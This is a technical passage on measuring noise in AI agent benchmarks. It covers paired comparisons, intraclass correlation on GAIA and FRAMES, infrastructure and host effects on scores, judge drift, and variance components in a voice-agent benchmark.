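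Pairing removes task noise but not run noise. On any one task, the two agents' random choices are independent of each other, so all the covariance comes from their success rates, pᵢ and qᵢ. The variance of the difference is therefore

Var(A − B) = Var(pᵢ − qᵢ) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + average of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)

If two agents are each as noisy as DeepSWE-preview and attempt separate samples of 500 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 2.1 × √2, or 3.0 points. If they attempt the same 500 tasks and both have the same success rate on each task, the task noise cancels and the standard error is 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points. This matches Wang's rule of thumb that a paired difference has about the same standard error as one model's score.

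To get below that, the evaluator has to average over repeated runs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, an unpaired comparison of models that score around 50% needs a difference of at least 11 percentage points to be significant. By the rule of thumb, pairing alone would lower this to about 8 points. Wang gives a figure of 2 to 4 points for pairing combined with averaging over many answers.

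Wang's other example comes from training, where developers test successive saved versions of a model, called checkpoints. The difference between two scores divided by its standard error is called z, and the usual threshold for significance is 1.96. On one training curve for SWE-bench Verified, averaging over five checkpoints raised z from 1.7 to 3.5. If all the noise had been run noise and the measured difference had stayed the same, z would have risen by a factor of √5, to 3.8. The actual z was close to that, so task noise can have played only a small part.

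Averaging can reveal differences too small to matter. Wang imagines 100 true/false questions on which one model is right 60% of the time and another 61%. With one answer per question, the standard error of the 1-point gap is 7 points, but with enough answers per question the gap becomes statistically significant. An evaluator still has to decide how large a difference is worth acting on.

Pairing also cannot make up for having very few tasks. When scores are pass or fail, only tasks that exactly one agent solves help show which is better. If one agent solves W₁ of these tasks and the other solves W₂, the z-statistic for the difference is approximately (W₁ − W₂)/√(W₁ + W₂). Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared three scaffolds, which they call harnesses, on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Two runs typically disagreed on about six tasks. A split of six to zero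 is just significant in an exact test, but five to zero is not, so no true difference between scaffolds, however large, would be detected 80% of the time. With 445 easier tasks, the smallest difference detectable at that rate was about 5 points.

### Which noise is left

Wang compared all pairs of models with similar scores across many benchmarks and reports that the total noise in a paired comparison can be predicted from the models' accuracy. Wang also reports that at the usual temperatures of 0.7 to 1, paired run noise is typically larger than paired task noise, so averaging over runs can greatly improve a comparison.

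To explain the first finding, Wang assumes that success rates across tasks follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, a U-shaped curve with most tasks near 0 or 1. Task noise and run noise then each make up half of one model's variance. If two models have the same success rate on every task, their task noise cancels and their run noise adds up to p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's score. DeepSWE-preview's even split fits the assumption well, but the other two agents in the table have less run noise than it predicts.

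How much task noise contributes to a paired difference depends on how alike the models are. Wang's results page, *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), covers 150 checkpoints from training runs on SWE-bench Verified. The standard error of a paired difference is 1.9 points, but task noise alone would give only 0.22. Task noise is small here because the checkpoints have a lot in common, so the same tasks are hard for them.

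Liu and Han's results allow a similar check on finished agents. The expected share of tasks on which two agents disagree is the sum of their run variances plus the average of (pᵢ − qᵢ)². On the 45 hard tasks, two runs of the same agent disagreed on a median of 13% of tasks. The figure was also 13% when the scaffold changed but the model stayed the same, so changing the scaffold added little disagreement beyond run noise. When the model changed, the figure was 26%. Success rates on individual tasks therefore differed considerably between models, partly because some models were better overall.

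*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite of Wang's second result. Its agents predict the results of published experiments by ranking the experimental conditions, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true rankings. Across nine combinations of model, effort setting and scaffold, 49% of the variance in single-run scores came from different combinations doing well on different tasks, which pairing does not remove. Run noise accounted for 20%, although the repeated runs used to measure it all came from one combination. Two effort settings of the same model had the most similar task-by-task results, with a correlation of 0.56, compared with a median of 0.26 for other pairs. When agents differ this much in which tasks they do well on, adding tasks improves a comparison more than adding runs. Wang's data came entirely from tests with right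 and wrong answers, so the type of score may also contribute to the disagreement.

### When the tasks are the target

Task noise can be ignored when the evaluator cares only about the tasks in the test. A company may want an agent for 40 recurring jobs and test it on exactly those jobs. A developer may want to know whether an update has broken anything in a fixed set of checks. In these cases the test includes every task of interest, so only run noise matters. The 36 sweeps per agent calculated earlier for a 1-point gap would show which agent is better at those 500 SWE-bench tasks, but not which is better at fixing software in general.

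NIST calls the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy in its 2026 announcement *New Report*. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Kotawala (2026) argues in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* that a gap on the given questions is a fixed quantity and needs no significance test. For agents, only the gap between average success rates is fixed, and the evaluator still has to estimate it from repeated runs.

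### What pairing cannot do for a leaderboard

Leaderboards often print one error bar beside each agent. Pairing cannot narrow these bars because it relies on the covariance between two agents' results. Two agents with standard errors of 2.1 points might have a difference with a standard error of 2.1 or 3.0, depending on how similar their success rates are on each task, and the error bars do not show which. Wang recommends that leaderboard maintainers calculate the noise for every pair of agents and release the results for each question, ideally with several answers per question.

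Comparing more agents also raises the chance of a false finding. The 13 combinations in Tu and colleagues' full comparison form 78 pairs. If all 13 were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about four false differences on average. Correcting for this raises the gap that a test can detect with 80% power from 2.8 standard errors to as much as 4.3. After the correction, Tu and colleagues separated a leading group of six from six of the other seven, but found no significant differences within either group of six.

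Kotawala calculated that unpaired comparisons on one public leaderboard needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as paired ones. But even with the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, four of the nine gaps between adjacently ranked models in the top ten were too small to detect with 80% power. The number rose to six after allowing for similarities between questions on the same subject.

A ranking of agents that is stable across reruns of one set of tasks may change on another set. When Tu and colleagues simulated reruns on the same tasks, the top six stayed above the other seven 98.6% of the time. When they also resampled the tasks, this fell to 69.2%.

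## Intraclass correlation on GAIA and FRAMES

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variance in single-run scores that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues at the search company You.com propose reporting the ICC beside every agent's accuracy. They estimated it by running agents up to 64 times on each question of two benchmarks.

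### How the coefficient is computed

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, start from a model in which each score is the overall mean, plus an effect of the question, plus noise that differs from run to run. If the question effects have variance σ_b² and the noise has variance σ_w², then

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Suppose each question gets k runs. The within-question mean square, MSW, is the variance between runs of the same question, averaged over questions, and it estimates σ_w². The between-question mean square, MSB, is k times the variance of the questions' average scores. It estimates kσ_b² + σ_w², because an average of k runs still contains some run noise. Solving for the two variances gives the one-way coefficient, ICC(1,1):

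ICC(1,1) = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSW)

The four probes from the first section had 3, 2, 1 and 0 successes in three runs each. Their averages have a sample variance of 0.185, so MSB is 0.556. The variances within the probes are 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 0, so MSW is 0.167. The ICC is 0.389 / 0.889, or 0.44.

The one-way version treats a question's runs as interchangeable. Two other versions suit runs that come in batches, such as one batch per day or per judge. If every score drops by the same amount on the second day, the absolute-agreement version, ICC(2,1), counts the drop as error, while the consistency version, ICC(3,1), ignores it. Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating all three. Nearly equal values suggest that the batches do not differ systematically. If consistency is clearly higher than agreement, the batches do differ systematically, and the one-way figure is misleading.

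### Results from 64 runs per question

GAIA tests general assistants on questions with short answers that may require web searches, calculations or reading files. Mustahsan and colleagues used its 165 validation questions, which come in three levels of difficulty. FRAMES has 824 questions that require combining facts from several documents, of which they sampled 50. They ran most agents 64 times per question in October 2025, and a language model, o4-mini, compared each answer with the correct one. These are the GAIA results for two OpenAI models with web search:

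| GAIA level | Questions | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o ICC | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 22.7% | 0.561 | 62.3% | 0.774 |
| 2 | 86 | 23.2% | 0.662 | 54.2% | 0.745 |
| 3 | 26 | 6.6% | 0.304 | 44.2% | 0.629 |

On FRAMES, the abstract gives an ICC range of 0.4955 to 0.7118, but the full results for eight agents go up to 0.735, for GPT-4o with search. GPT-5 with search had the lowest ICC and the highest accuracy, 77.3%.

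Some of the noise in these figures comes from outside the agents. A run that took longer than 120 seconds counted as a wrong answer, so a slow server could turn a success into a failure. Mustahsan and colleagues also did not measure how often o4-mini would grade the same answer differently, although they expected the effect to be small.

### How many repeats a stable estimate needs

The published ICCs fall as the number of runs grows. For GPT-4o on GAIA Level 3, the estimate is 0.428 from two runs per question, 0.341 from eight and 0.304 from 64. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that the ICC settles by 8 to 16 runs on structured tasks and takes at least 32 on complex ones.

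Most of this fall comes from their formula, which estimates σ_b² as the variance of the questions' average scores without subtracting the run noise left in those averages, σ_w²/k. This noise is half of σ_w² with two runs per question and negligible with 64. For GPT-4o on Level 1, adding σ_w²/k to the 64-run estimate of σ_b² predicts an ICC of 0.64 from two runs and 0.58 from eight, close to the published 0.65 and 0.59. The mean-square formula subtracts this noise, so it would give about the right value on average even from two runs, though with more scatter.

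More runs also cannot make up for too few questions. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a standard error of at most 0.03 for the ICC. The usual large-sample formula, which assumes normally distributed scores, gives a standard error of about 0.06 for GPT-4o on the 26 Level 3 questions, even with 64 runs of each. Reaching 0.03 would take more than 100 questions.

### Averaging several runs

ICC(1,1) describes a single run. Averaging k runs of each question divides σ_w² by k, which leads to the Spearman-Brown formula:

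reliability of a k-run average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

The previous section used DeepSWE-preview's 34.4% success rate in R2E-Gym and its standard deviation of 1.5 points between sweeps to split its variance about evenly between tasks and runs. For a single run of a single task, the within-task variance is 500 × 0.015², or 0.1125, out of a total of 0.2257. The ICC is therefore about 0.50, and averaging eight runs raises it to about 0.89.

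These figures are very uncertain because the standard deviation of 1.5 points was estimated from only ten sweeps. A 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 1.0 to 2.7 points. A value of 1.0 would give an ICC of 0.76, while 2.7 would make the within-task variance larger than the total variance, which is impossible. The interval is therefore consistent with any ICC from 0 to 0.76.

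The results for individual tasks narrow this down. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, the agent's chance of a mixed result in five runs, averaged over tasks, was 37.4%. If a task has success rate p and run variance v = p(1 − p), its chance of a mixed result is

1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵ = 5v(1 − v)

The average of v(1 − v) is therefore 0.0748. Because v cannot exceed 0.25, its average must be between 0.081 and 0.100. The ICC is then between 0.56 and 0.64, and the reliability of an eight-run average is between 0.91 and 0.93. These ranges ignore a small sampling error in the 37.4%. The first ICC estimate of 0.50 was somewhat low.

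The same formula applies to repeated judgments. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 solutions to a space-mission problem five times each. The ICC was 0.748 for a single score and 0.937 for the average of five. With only 20 solutions, the 95% interval for the single-score ICC ran from 0.59 to 0.87.

### The same agent on different questions

GPT-4o's ICC on GAIA is much lower at Level 3 than at Level 1 because its success rate differed less between questions. It failed almost every Level 3 question almost every time, so the variance between questions was only 0.019, against 0.100 at Level 1. Mustahsan and colleagues describe its single-run results at Level 3 as essentially unreliable, but its results on repeated runs of the same question varied less there than at Level 1. The published figures imply a within-question variance of 0.044 at Level 3 and 0.078 at Level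 1.

An evaluator could also raise an ICC without changing the agent. Adding 500 impossible tasks to SWE-bench Verified would halve both DeepSWE-preview's success rate, to 17.2%, and its average within-task variance, to 0.056. The total variance would fall only to 0.142, so the ICC would rise from 0.50 to 0.60.

*Estimation of an inter-rater intra-class correlation coefficient that overcomes common assumption violations* warns that pooling very diverse patients inflates the ICC above what a clinic would see in practice. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) simulated a judge with a constant error rate of 4.72% and found that KR-20, a related reliability coefficient, rose from 0.01 to 0.68 when the answers became more varied in quality.

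Very similar objects can produce the opposite surprise, a low ICC with high agreement. Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate 57 treatment plans for fictional rheumatology patients, twice each at temperature 0:

| Rating | Exact agreement | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Risk level | 88% | 0.16 |
| Agreement with clinical guidelines | 84% | 0.83 |

The judge rated 52 of the 57 plans high-risk. Two unrelated sets of ratings with that split would agree about 84% of the time by chance, so the observed 88% agreement is weak evidence that the judge can recognise a lower-risk plan. It changed its risk rating on seven plans, more than the five it had rated lower-risk. The guideline ratings were more evenly spread, so a similar rate of agreement was much less likely by chance. Tempest-Walters expects the risk rating to be more useful where cases differ more in severity,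 but did not test this.

In Mustahsan and colleagues' study, the objects of measurement are questions. GPT-5's ICC of 0.774 means that a single run distinguishes fairly well between questions GPT-5 usually gets right and those it usually gets wrong. The ICC does not measure whether the benchmark can distinguish GPT-5 from another agent. Two agents with identical success rates on every question would have the same ICC, perhaps a high one, but no number of runs could separate them. Measuring the reliability of agent rankings requires a different calculation, which the section on leaderboards covers.

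### Does a real gain need a higher ICC?

Mustahsan and colleagues write that when a developer replaces one agent with another inside a larger system, accuracy improvements "are only trustworthy if ICC also improves". Consistency matters in this case because the rest of the system has to handle whatever the agent does. If two agents have the same accuracy on the same questions, the one with the higher ICC is more consistent. At 73% accuracy, for example, both have a total variance of 0.197, so an agent with an ICC of 0.66 has a within-question variance of 0.067, and one with an ICC of 0.30 has a within-question variance of 0.138.

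The rule fails when two agents differ in accuracy. An agent that always answers the same half of the questions correctly and always fails the other half has an accuracy of 50% and an ICC of 1. A replacement that succeeds 90% of the time on every question has an ICC of 0, because no question is harder for it than any other. The 40-point improvement is real, and enough runs would confirm it.

A less extreme case occurs on FRAMES, where GPT-5 with search scored 13.8 points higher than GPT-4o with search but had a lower ICC (0.496 against 0.735). With 64 runs of each question, run noise gives the difference a standard error of only about 0.7 points, so lucky runs cannot explain the gain on those 50 questions. The gain is less certain to hold on other questions, and neither ICC helps determine whether it would. Task noise gives the difference a standard error of about 7 points, although this ignores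 the fact that both agents answered the same questions, and accounting for that would probably reduce it.

The rule fails in the other direction on GAIA Level 3. GPT-5's ICC was about twice GPT-4o's, which Mustahsan and colleagues read as a gain in consistency. But its within-question variance was also about twice as high (0.094 against 0.044). GPT-5 was far more accurate, but its result on a given question was harder to predict. The within-question variance, which Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend reporting, is therefore more informative than the ICC for a developer who needs predictable behaviour. The standard error of the paired difference is the right tool for deciding whether an accuracy gain is real.

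### Re-running recorded results

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeated runs would reproduce the recorded scores. They took 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, and had each of five agents repeat every task five times. The benchmark sorts scores into pass, partial and fail bands, and the paper calls a task "varied" if its five repeats do not all fall in the same band. The table shows the share of varied tasks and how far their average score on the repeats, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from the recorded score.

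| Agent | Varied tasks | Change after a recorded pass | Change after a recorded failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% | −0.31 | +0.47 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 28% | −0.24 | +0.56 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 24% | −0.12 | +0.27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22% | −0.30 | +0.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% | −0.22 | +0.50 |

The average change across all tasks was +0.03 or less for every agent. Anyone comparing only the overall scores would have concluded that almost nothing had changed.

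As Sediqin and colleagues point out, the bands largely determine the direction of these changes. A varied task with a recorded pass must have at least one repeat below the pass band, and a varied task with a recorded failure must have one above the fail band. But passes would tend to fall and failures to rise even without selecting the varied tasks, because of regression to the mean. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of students with extremely high midterm marks, who on average do less well in the final exam because some of them had good luck in the midterm that does not carry over.

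For tasks scored as pass or fail, the ICC determines the size of the effect. If an agent's overall success rate is p, then on a second run it should succeed at these rates:

tasks it passed the first time: p + ICC × (1 − p)

tasks it failed the first time: p × (1 − ICC)

With a pass rate p of 34.4% and an ICC of 0.6, DeepSWE-preview would, on a second run, pass about 74% of the tasks it had passed before and about 14% of those it had failed. Its overall pass rate would stay at 34.4%. A developer who changed the agent and re-ran only the 328 failed tasks would see about 45 new successes even if the change had no effect, and adding them to the old score would raise it by 9 points.

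The instability was concentrated in a few tasks. In a larger set of 87 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a between-task variance of 0.143 and a within-task variance of 0.040, for an ICC of 0.78. The standard deviation of scores was 0.007 for the median task and 0.350 for the tasks with varied scores. Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once in five repeats, and passed 12 of them every time.

Newer models were not consistently more stable. Claude Opus 5.5's results varied on 38% of the Agents' Last Exam tasks, compared with 22% for Opus 5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, they varied on 27% of tasks, compared with 36% for Opus 5. The Terminal-Bench runs came from public leaderboard submissions, so their scaffolds and settings may also have differed.

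The share of tasks with varied results depends on the number of repeats as well as on the agent. A task that an agent passes 90% of the time has a 41% chance of a mixed result in five runs, and more runs would increase that chance. The share can also change between rounds of testing. In one round of five repeats, 25.3% of Sonnet's 87 tasks varied. When Sediqin and colleagues repeated 50 of these tasks in a separate round with the same configuration, 23 varied, where they would have expected about 13. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, and they do not identify another cause.

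## The same test on another machine or another day

On Agents' Last Exam, the second round of repeats was less stable than the first, and nobody has identified the cause. In a later round, the machine may have less memory, the company hosting the model may have altered it, a website that a task depends on may have moved, or a different judge may be scoring the answers. A full retest captures the effects of any such changes as well as the nondeterminism within one set-up.

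### Memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0

In Terminal-Bench 2.0, the agent works on each of 89 tasks inside a container, an isolated environment with its own share of a machine's memory and processor time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that when the company's engineers ran the benchmark on their own cluster, their scores did not match the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

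The cause was how the cluster enforced each task's recommended resources. A container system reserves a guaranteed allocation of memory for each container and kills the container if its memory use reaches a hard limit. The engineers had set both to the recommended figure, so if an agent's program exceeded it even briefly, the system killed the container and the run failed. The leaderboard used a different hosting service, which tolerates a temporary excess.

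The engineers then tested six configurations, from the strict one to one with no limit, using the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. These are the results for three of them:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | about +2 points (p = 0.40) |
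| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

Tripling the memory limit cut errors by 3.7 points but raised success by only about 2, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Raising the limit further cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised success by almost 4. Even if every run saved from a crash had succeeded, at least 2 of those points must have come from runs that would otherwise have finished and failed, so the extra memory was now helping the agent solve tasks.

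In one task, for example, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some agents start by installing many data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other agents write the mathematics from scratch, which needs much less memory. A memory limit can therefore change which of two agents scores higher, as well as lower both scores.

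The evidence for the overall effect is stronger than the evidence for where the pattern reverses. A 2-point gain with a p-value of 0.40 implies a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the true effect of tripling the limit could be anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 6. With the same standard error, the further gain of almost 4 points would not be significant on its own.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Over 227 problems with ten runs each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends that benchmark designers specify both settings for each task and set them far enough apart to prevent accidental kills but close enough that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. It also advises distrusting leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the agents ran under matching, documented configurations. Its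 engineers had the impression that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly. They did not measure this, but they suggest spreading runs over several days.

The test can change too. In version 2.1, Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of its 89 tasks. Eight had too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish consistently. Nine relied on outside software or websites that had changed since release, even though the maintainers had saved fixed copies of the containers. The repairs raised the score of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by 12.1% with the model Opus 4.6.

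Terminal-Bench 4.0 sets its resource limits by Anthropic's method and allows eight hours for each task. The benchmark's version numbers now show whether old results are comparable with new ones. A change in the first number means agents must run the tasks again, a change in the second means evaluators need only regrade the saved runs, and a change in the third means old results remain comparable.

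### The company that serves the model

Many companies host the same open-weight models and sell access through an API. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, tested several of these models on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, with four runs each. Every model's scores depended on the host. For the model GLM-4.6, The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives figures of about 80% at the hosts Together and Fireworks and below 40% at Mancer and AtlasCloud. Run noise cannot explain a gap that large, because its standard error over four runs of 198 questions is at most √(0.25 / 792), or 1.8 points.

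Many of the failures occurred because some hosts rejected requests that arrived too quickly, returned empty answers, or cut answers off at a shorter length than they advertised. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then marked the answer wrong. It normally resolves such errors before publishing benchmark results. The 40-point gap therefore overstates how much the hosted models themselves differ. Results also depend on how requests reach a host. Fireworks was among the best hosts for GLM-4.6 when Epoch called it directly, but it returned errors and truncated answers through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts.

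Other faults produce no error message. When Epoch ran gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, the reasoning-effort setting never reached the model, and it scored the same at low, medium and high effort. An evaluator who did not know this might have concluded that extra reasoning did not help.

Agents are more likely to encounter such faults than models that answer single questions, because an agent calls the model many times in each run. If 1% of calls fail and the scaffold does not retry them, a run of 31 calls has a 27% chance of at least one failure. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own API format and the standard one most evaluators use.

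Scores can also differ between a developer's API and its chatbot. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by both routes, within seconds of each other so that changes over time could not explain the results. Accuracy was 3.4 points higher through the API, and agreement between two runs of the same question was 2.1 points higher. The developers do not disclose exactly which model version each chatbot uses, so part of the gap may come from different versions.

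### Two gradings a week apart

In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) had Claude Code grade handwritten university computer graphics exams, each worth 20 marks. A week later, Claude Code regraded 15 of the exams in a fresh session with the same model, software version and instructions.

The overall ICC for absolute agreement was 0.96, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 0.99. A paper's mark changed by 0.78 on average and by 2 at most. The papers' marks had a standard deviation of about 3.8, so the standard error of measurement is 3.8 × √(1 − 0.96), or about 0.8 marks. Agreement was weaker on the one drawing question, where the ICC was 0.52 and only five of the 15 papers got the same mark twice.

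The agent was also more generous than AlGhamdi on both occasions. Its marks averaged 1.18 higher the first time and 1.36 higher the second than the marks AlGhamdi had given without seeing the agent's. On a separate set of 20 papers, the agent's marks averaged 0.68 higher. The high ICC is no evidence against such a bias. AlGhamdi was the only human grader, so some of the difference may be due to AlGhamdi's strictness.

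AlGhamdi chose a week because the model was unlikely to change in that time, so the study provides little evidence about drift. It also cannot separate an effect of the date from ordinary run noise, because doing so would require at least two runs on each date.

### Five months of job interviews

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, followed Zara, an agent that conducts video interviews for the recruiting firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 of its interviews in 14 batches. They rated nine aspects, such as response delay and audio quality, and Zhang and Esposito averaged the ratings into one index.

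Reviewer A worked alone until 21 May, when Reviewer B joined and began scoring about half of each batch. On the same batches, B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's, so the average score would have dropped then even if the agent had stayed the same.

Between the batches of 9 May and 10 August, the raw average rose by only 0.13 standard deviations. B had graded 43% of the August batch, which lowered the batch's average by 0.43 × 0.79, or 0.34. After correcting for this, Zhang and Esposito estimate that the agent's score rose by 0.48. From the end of March to 10 August, the corrected rise was 0.53, while the raw scores showed almost no trend.

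This correction was possible only because both reviewers had scored interviews from the same batches. If B had replaced A, nobody could have told a stricter reviewer from a worse agent. Each aspect also needs its own correction, because B was 1.40 standard deviations harsher than A on response delay but reported critical failures less often, in 2.0% of interviews compared with 5.0% for A.

A's scores alone, which need no correction, rose slightly faster than the corrected index. They would also have risen if A had gradually become more lenient, or if the candidates had changed in a way that made interviews go more smoothly. The mix of candidates did change over the period. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems, which is some outside evidence for the rise.

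The largest single improvement, 0.34 standard deviations, came in late May, seven weeks after the most recent software release. The firm may have changed a setting without logging it, the model's supplier may have updated the model under the same name, or the candidates may have been different. Unexplained changes like this limit how long an evaluation stays useful. If the agent's true score drifts at random with a variance of q per week, and the last evaluation left an error variance of P, then after h weeks

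standard error = √(P + qh)

Zhang and Esposito estimate the weekly drift, √q, at 0.086 standard deviations. At that rate, the standard error reaches 0.20 after about five weeks, equal to the largest change they observed around any release. Five weeks is only a rough guide, because the 95% interval runs from 1 to 21 weeks and the score moved in a few jumps, not steadily as the formula assumes.

### Telling drift in the agent from drift in the measurement

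The first precaution is to specify, or "pin", an exact, dated version of the model, the scaffold and the judge, though the model may still change. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected unannounced changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. They sent each model the letter "x", recorded the probabilities it gave to possible first tokens of its reply, and tested whether the average probabilities had shifted. This check would cost about 14 cents a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices. It works only with hosts that disclose these probabilities, and it cannot show whether a change would affect benchmark scores.

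To separate a change in the agent from a change in the judge, an evaluator needs two things from the first occasion: a fixed set of anchor probes, which the agent attempts again on every later occasion, and the saved runs. The current judge then scores the old runs as well as the new ones. Suppose the averages are as follows:

| Runs of the anchor probes | Judge | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 70 |
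| Old | Current | 66 |
| New | Current | 69 |

The reported score has fallen from 70 to 69. The old runs have not changed, so their 4-point drop must come from the judge. Under the same judge, the new runs score 3 points higher than the old ones. The evaluator still has to check whether this difference exceeds run noise, which takes several runs per probe.

A monitor with few saved answers may miss a change in the judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested a monitor that keeps rescoring saved answers with known human ratings while new answers come in. The judge changed from one Gemini model to another, which moved average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 saved answers, rescoring one for every five new answers, the monitor detected the change in all 60 trials on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 saved answers, rescoring one for every 20 new answers, it detected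 the change in 4 of 60 trials on each dataset. When Li simulated a much harsher judge, the monitor with the smaller set reacted so slowly that it wrongly attributed the drop in scores to the product in 48 of 60 trials on the first dataset.

Checking more often with an ordinary significance test doesn't solve the problem, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. When Li repeated such a test after each rescoring, it raised an alarm in 75% of trials where nothing had changed.

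An average can also hide how a judge's scoring has changed. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of several models score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5, and an evaluator could largely correct the average by subtracting a constant. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so an evaluator would have to rescore the old items instead. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which made it useless as a judge for this purpose. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls to the judge are enough to tell these cases apart, but a small set of proposals gives a less accurate measure of the size of a shift. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on 48 anchor proposals but 0.73 stricter on the larger pool. The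 section on the AILuminate study covers disagreement between unrelated judges.

If the judge is stable and the new runs still score lower, the cause could be the agent, the model's host or the test environment. Many coding tasks come with a reference solution that should always pass. If that solution later fails, the environment or the tests have changed, and the evaluator should repair the task before comparing the agent's scores.

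## Separating the agent from the judge: the EVA-Bench voice agent study

When a language model grades an agent's runs, the variation in scores between runs reflects the judge's inconsistency as well as the agent's. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately. The benchmark, by researchers at the software company ServiceNow, tests agents that deal with callers by phone.

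EVA-Bench has 213 scenarios: 50 for an airline, 83 for a healthcare personnel office and 80 for an IT help desk. In each one, a simulated caller asks for something specific, such as a later flight, and the agent looks up and changes records with its tools. One program checks whether the final database is correct, and another scores the timing of the agent's replies. Language models grade most of the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 grades faithfulness, meaning whether the agent kept to its policies and the facts it had. GPT-5.2 grades whether the conversation made progress and whether the replies were short enough to follow by ear. Gemini 3 Flash uses the recording to check whether the agent spoke codes, dates and amounts correctly.

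### Scenarios, runs and gradings

Bogavelli and colleagues used four systems for the variance analysis. Two chain a speech recogniser, a language model and a speech synthesiser, and the other two process audio directly. Each system ran every scenario five times, and the judge graded each run three times. Each system therefore had 1,065 runs and, for each judged metric, 3,195 gradings.

The design is nested, because each grading belongs to one run and each run belongs to one scenario. For each system and metric, the researchers fitted a mixed-effects model:

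Y = μ + S + R + J

Y is the score from one grading of one run. The fixed term, μ, is the system's average score in a domain (airline, personnel or IT). The other three terms are random. S is the scenario's average minus μ, R is the run's average minus its scenario's average, and J is the grading's score minus its run's average. Their variances, σ_S², σ_R² and σ_J², add up to the total variance within a domain.

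The researchers estimated these variances by restricted maximum likelihood, which looks for the values that best explain the observed scores after allowing for the estimation of the domain averages. When every scenario has the same number of runs and gradings, the method gives the same answer as working backwards from the last step:

σ_J² = average variance among the three gradings of a run

σ_R² = average variance among a scenario's five run averages, minus σ_J²/3

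σ_S² = variance among scenario averages within a domain, minus σ_R²/5 and σ_J²/15

If a subtraction would give a negative variance, the method sets that component to zero.

For the system built on Google's Gemma 4 31B, the published variance components for faithfulness are about 0.030 for gradings, 0.068 for runs and 0.048 for scenarios. Averaging three gradings per run leaves about 0.010 of judge noise (0.030 / 3), so the run averages within a scenario would have a variance of about 0.078. Subtracting the judge noise gives the 0.068 for runs.

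### Where the variance lay

The table shows the range across the four systems as a percentage of total variance. Only the two chained systems have a score for the transcription of key details.

| Metric | Scenarios | Runs | Judge repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 20.9–41.9 | 40.4–65.1 | 14.0–20.6 |
| Conversation progress | 4.0–20.9 | 54.4–59.1 | 23.2–36.8 |
| Conciseness | 7.8–26.4 | 42.0–56.7 | 30.4–37.5 |
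| Accuracy of speech | 0.0–21.1 | 69.4–80.4 | 9.5–28.4 |
| Transcription of key details | 19.7–26.1 | 68.4–72.0 | 5.5–8.2 |
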